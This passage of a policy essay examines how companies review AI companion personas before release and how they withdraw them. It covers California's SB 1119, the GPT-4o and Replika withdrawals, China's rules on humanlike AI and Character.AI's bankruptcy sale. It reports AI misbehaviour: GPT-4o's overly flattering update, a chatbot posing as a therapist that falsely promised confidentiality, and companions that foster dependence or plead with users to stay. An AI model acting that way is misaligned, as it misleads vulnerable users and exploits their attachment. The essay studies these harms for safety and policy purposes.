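OpenAI's wish for long-term research is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the effects of explicit chats. But unless the company specifies what it needs to find out, it could cite "long-term research" to justify either an endless delay or a sudden launch. It could, for example, randomly assign adult volunteers to a romantic companion with or without explicit content, follow them for six months, and decide beforehand how large an increase in dependence would rule the feature out. The advisers' other objection, about minors, depends on the error rate of age checks and doesn't require such a trial.

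A feature is harder to reject if the company announces it before reviewing it, because the company then has to disappoint people in public. A provider that wants outside advice to influence its decision should seek that advice before making any promises.

### What California will require

California will soon require companies to carry out part of this process. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified version. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text.

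The assessment must summarise the company's tests for physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. It must also describe the test methods and identify the outside experts who helped develop new ones. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why. Every company must then take reasonable measures against each risk it identified and document those measures.

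Several of the law's other rules apply directly to personas. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving praise out of proportion to the context. By default, long-term memory and push notifications are off, and children can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

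Unlike New York's S9051B, California's rule on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

The duty to assess risks has two important gaps. One is that the company will usually be the first to judge whether an update is a "substantial modification", meaning one that "materially changes its functionality or performance". OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so a company in the same position might have skipped the assessment in good faith. A provider can close this gap for itself by treating any change to a persona's prompt or training as substantial until a short test shows otherwise.

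The assessment also covers only chatbots that children may use. A company that offers a romantic companion only to adults must check their ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess how the companion affects them. The European Union's proposed KIDS Act, which would also require risk assessments before release, focuses on minors too.

California's law also requires independent audits. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before a company first releases a companion chatbot if that is later. After that, the company needs an audit every two years and before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits until 2032, though they still have to assess risks.

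Legislators weakened the audit requirements before passing the bill. The June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), required an audit every year, sent the full reports to the attorney general and let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. Successive bill summaries reproduced by CalMatters show that legislators also dropped an annual public report and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors. Under the final law, the company sends the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

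### What other officials have asked for

In its September 2025 orders to seven companies, the US Federal Trade Commission also asked how they develop and approve characters, test for harm before release, monitor for it afterwards, and enforce their own rules. Providers can use these questions as a checklist and should be able to answer them about any character they offer. Meta would have found them awkward to answer, because its legal, policy and engineering staff had reportedly approved rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

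Companies' answers to such orders usually stay confidential, so parents and researchers can't use them to compare one company's reviews with another's. The answers may still help the Commission decide what to investigate.

In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, 42 state attorneys general asked the major AI companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional output before release, commit to publishing the results before launch, and have well-documented procedures for recalling a chatbot they couldn't fix. They also asked the companies to name the executives responsible, and to let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the companies' approval.

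The attorneys general's request to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" applies most directly to the GPT-4o episode. A provider could meet it by giving the final decision on a persona to someone whose pay and targets don't depend on usage. The product team could still argue for a popular version, but only that person could overrule the testers. The letter has no legal force, although attorneys general can sue companies under existing consumer protection laws.

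The measure of dependence that Manzini and colleagues want would help reviews more than the 20-day simulations that Shen and colleagues recommend. Without such a measure, a team can't set a precise limit on dependence, the harm it worries about most.

### Independence, cost and box-ticking

An advisory council can provide knowledge that a product team lacks, but it has little independence if the company chooses its members, decides what they see and can ignore their advice. The public learned of the council's vote on adult mode from a newspaper, not from OpenAI. A council would have more influence if the company agreed in advance to publish its advice and explain any decision to reject it. A veto would give the council even more influence, but it would also let a few experts whom users didn't choose make decisions about adults' private lives.

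Auditors under California's law have more protection. They must come from outside the company, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor certifies the findings under penalty of perjury. But the company selects and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again two years later. The company can also forbid auditors to copy or remove documents.

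SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the one with the rules on auditors' independence applies only if another bill, AB 1405, doesn't take effect by 1 January 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September, so auditors' independence may well depend on that legislation rather than on SB 1119.

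Groups that don't need the company's permission are more independent still, though they usually see a product only after its release. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and found that promised safeguards weren't working. The group criticised the product even though it had worked with OpenAI earlier that year on a proposed California ballot measure about chatbots. OpenAI could have fixed the safeguards before teenagers relied on them if it had given the group the same access a month before launch.

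Industry's main objection is cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said they would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119* (2026) also projected significant one-time costs for the attorney general to write regulations and major annual costs to report on audits. The final law requires neither the regulations nor the reports.

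The law reduces companies' costs by letting them cover a set of comparable chatbots with one assessment. This is sensible for a service with millions of characters, but only if the characters are comparable. A history tutor and a jealous boyfriend can run on the same model and still carry very different risks. The revenue threshold is harder to defend, because a small company's companion can have the same risky features as a large company's. A threshold based on the number of child users, or on features such as simulated intimacy, would match the risk more closely.

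A provider can keep its costs down in the same way, by spending most of its review effort on options that users find hard to stop using or whose harm they can't see. If it can't afford to test a romantic companion properly, it can't safely offer one.

A company could also document every step of a review while running weak tests. California's auditors report on whether a company has established and followed policies that comply with the law. The audit must also cover how the company tested whether its measures work, which offers some protection against weak testing. But OpenAI's April 2025 update had been through automated tests, safety tests, expert testers and an A/B test, and a fifth check would have made little difference if OpenAI had still let the A/B result outweigh everything else.

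A provider could test its review process by occasionally submitting a persona that it has deliberately made too flattering, without telling the reviewers, to see whether they stop it. OpenAI could use the update it withdrew for being too flattering as its first test.

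## Changing or withdrawing a persona people rely on

The last step in a pre-release review is to withdraw an option that exceeds its limits. Losing an emoji control hardly affects users, but losing a companion can hurt the people attached to it, including some it was helping. A provider should therefore plan how to withdraw a persona before launching it, because the provider may later find that both keeping and removing it do harm.

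Users can do little to protect themselves, because a companion stops working without the provider's model, servers and stored memories. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined a random sample of 500 posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions and found that 50 were about losing a companion, leaving one or finding it changed. It also found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships.

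### Replika in 2023

Until February 2023, Replika's paying users could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their AI companions. On 3 February, an Italian regulator issued an order citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by strengthening its age checks, but it also removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

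*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. People were also posting far more overall, so the negative share grew less, from about 25 to 38 percent. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and moderators put up links to suicide prevention hotlines. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. People who post on Reddit were probably among the most upset, so these figures can't show how many of Replika's users suffered.

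On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

The same researchers also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale. The average was 8.5 if the companion stayed the same and 50.6 if it turned cold. In a second experiment, with 302 users, even improvements caused some sense of loss. Better language skills raised the average from 13.9 to 21.4, and an upgrade that let the companion love hundreds of other users at once raised it to 40.0. A team that checks only whether a new model is more capable would miss these reactions.

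The complaint about sexual content concerned children, so Luka might have kept the feature for adults if it had checked users' ages effectively. A provider that launches an adult persona without an effective age check may have to withdraw it from everyone at short notice.

### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to the model that April, but many people loved the model's manner. After many requests from paying customers, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

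Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o that month. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or similar tasks. One user still had the app and the name of a companion called Rui, but saw the model as part of who Rui was, writing, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

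Lai also found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7 percent against 14.9 percent), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This suggests that giving people a choice may make a change seem fairer without making the loss much less painful, although the study's sample was narrow, covering only protesters on one social network.

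OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second withdrawal. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because newer models had better personalities and only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That share of ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time would be about 800,000 people, and those who had stayed with an old model for so long were probably among the most attached. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the replacement cold.

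OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who moved a companion from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in February would have lost it again within a month.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

Five Chinese agencies issued rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. *When AI Companions Disappear* summarises the main provisions.

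| Subject | What providers must do |
| --- | --- |
| Dependence | Not pander excessively to users or induce dependence that damages their real relationships |
| Minors | Offer them no virtual partners or relatives; identify minors and provide a minor mode |
| Long sessions | Remind users after every two hours of continuous use |
| Records | Let users copy and delete their chat histories |
| Closure | Announce it in advance, or promptly if that is impossible |
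| Serious safety risks | Take measures such as restricting functions or stopping the service |

The rules contain no similar blanket ban on virtual partners for adults, but several large companies closed their companion features to everyone. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao had posted a notice by 4 July and closed its feature on 15 July. It said users could view and save their histories until 15 October. Alibaba's Qianwen told users to copy their conversations before the feature closed and offered no way to retrieve them afterwards.

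Another ByteDance app, Maoxiang, stayed open with two-hour reminders and blocks for minors, so closing evidently wasn't the only possible response to the rules. However, these services differ, and the companies' reasons for closing aren't public.

The Associated Press's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes how this affected Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Other people in China had used companions to recreate relatives who had died, so a closure could mean losing those relatives again.

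Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press that China often regulates to prevent problems before they occur, and pointed to suicides among young Americans who had used AI companions. China's rules may prevent some such harm, but a regulator that wants to protect people from dependence also has to consider those already dependent when the rules take effect. The rules require notice of a closure but set no minimum notice period.

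### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle several families' lawsuits. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the company's platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

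Users' information would move to the new owner with the platform, so adults could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or associated data.

Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's assets. They say the data for sale include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. The buyer didn't exist until 13 November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the buyer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors.

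The exclusion of minors is valuable, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which users are minors, and its age limits were easy to evade. Deleting a child's account also doesn't remove whatever the company's models may have learned from the child's chats. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because the models may derive from data the company had no right to collect.

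Jones also quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." This can't be true of any character, because the company holds the conversation and may later have to sell it.

An adult who loves a character may welcome the sale, since the alternative could be losing the character for good, but still hate the idea of an investment firm owning two years of their private conversations. No single rule will suit everyone, so the new owner could ask each user whether to transfer, export or delete their history.

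### Ways to reduce the harm

Researchers have studied how people react to these losses much more than they have tested ways to soften them. The table compares five measures.

| Measure | What it can do for users | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Gives them time to save records and say goodbye | Users' accounts of several closures |
| Gradual change | Lets them adjust before the end | No trial |
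| Export of chats and settings | Keeps a record and may allow a rebuild | Users' accounts, with mixed results |
| Access to old versions | Keeps the same companion | One experiment with an imagined update |
| Limits on selling data | Keeps confidences from a new owner | Legal arguments, but no test with users |

Users of the companion app Soulmate realised it was in trouble a few days before it closed and had a chance to say goodbye, according to Scientific American. Many people seem to want that chance, as the voluntary farewells in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggest. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese network Weibo, describes the period between announcement and closure as time to save information and plan a move. But notice doesn't prevent sadness, which grew as Kirk and colleagues' trial neared its end.

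The notice should state plainly whether the change is permanent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. People who choose to leave may already have been readier to do so, so the finding doesn't prove that control over the ending helps. Still, letting users pick their own last day within the notice period would take little effort from a provider.

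Gradual change is hard to get right. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend a "sunset mode", according to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of their paper on OpenAI's forum. It would be safer to leave the companion's manner alone and first turn off the features that draw people in, such as notifications and rewards for daily use. Making the companion a little more distant each week so that people lose interest would resemble the update that produced the most mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, in which the companion turned cold.

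Exports are easy to provide and give users a record to keep, but they are less reliable for restoring the companion. *When AI Companions Disappear* reports that some users in China moved their histories and character descriptions to another service and felt that the companion had returned. Others found that the recreated companion invented shared memories or felt like a stranger. When somebody suggested rebuilding a companion on a home computer, another user replied that they didn't have a computer. A provider should export the character's settings as well as the chats, in a format that other services can read, and warn users that a different model may not behave the same way.

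Access to old versions has the best experimental support. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, the option to go back to the old version lowered mourning from 50.6 to 39.0 among people whose companion had turned cold. That was still far above the 16.2 among people who had the same option but whose companion hadn't changed. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar option for organisations, which can keep using some older models for a limited transition period while they adapt. Individuals who lose a companion have at least as good a reason to want a transition period.

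Keeping the old version available isn't suitable when a provider is withdrawing a persona because it is dangerous. If a companion encourages self-harm, the provider has to stop that immediately, even if users feel the character has changed. It can still remove only what the problem requires and explain what it changed and why.

Limits on selling data work best if the provider sets them before it needs money. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported in November that 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on the use of Character.AI customers' data, but the draft sale contract included none of them. A provider could promise from the start to transfer a user's intimate conversations only if that user consents, and to delete them otherwise. It would need to write this into its contracts and privacy policy,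 because a promise in a blog post may not bind a buyer.

### Attachment as a reason to keep a persona, or never to launch it

The case for keeping a persona is strongest when its users have little other support. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental health tools, treats distress after a sudden withdrawal as expected and warns of more extreme risks in rare cases, such as users with delusional attachments. Removing a companion to protect people from dependence could do the most harm to the users who are most dependent on it.

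If users' attachment were enough to justify keeping a persona, however, companies would benefit from making personas as hard to leave as possible. A companion that pleads with users to stay would be better protected from withdrawal than one that encourages them to see friends. The argument also leaves out future users, who aren't attached to the persona and would lose nothing if they never met it.

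Existing users therefore have a good claim to a careful ending, and sometimes to continued access, but their attachment is no reason to admit new users. Luka made this distinction in March 2023, when it restored the old Replika only for people who already had it. Suppose a companion gains 50,000 users a month and one in twenty becomes strongly attached. Closing it to new users six months before it shuts down would keep about 15,000 people from becoming strongly attached to a companion they would soon lose.

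The opposite argument is that a provider shouldn't create attachments that it will eventually have to break. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to a product's closure and the lack of natural endpoints among the traits that may make companions harmful. The paper's explanations of how these traits cause harm are hypotheses, but the risk of closure is hard to dispute, since any company can fail or change its plans.

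Future grief can't be a sufficient reason to refuse to offer an AI companion, since it would also be a reason not to get a dog. In a survey of 120 Replika users by De Freitas and colleagues, people expected to mourn a pet even more than their companion (74.8 against 64.0 out of 100). But dog owners know roughly how long a dog will live, and no company can end its life to save money. Companion users usually don't know how long their companion will be available, and the provider may not know either.

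The objection is therefore strongest against providers that can't say how they would shut a companion down. Before launch, a provider should commit to a minimum period of support, a notice period and a usable export. It should also set aside enough money to run the service through the notice period, and get legal advice on keeping that money available if it goes bankrupt. These commitments would make a companion more expensive to offer, but without them users bear most of the harm when it closes. A provider that replaces its models every few months would also have to keep an old one running for its companions, or tell users before they start that the character may soon change.
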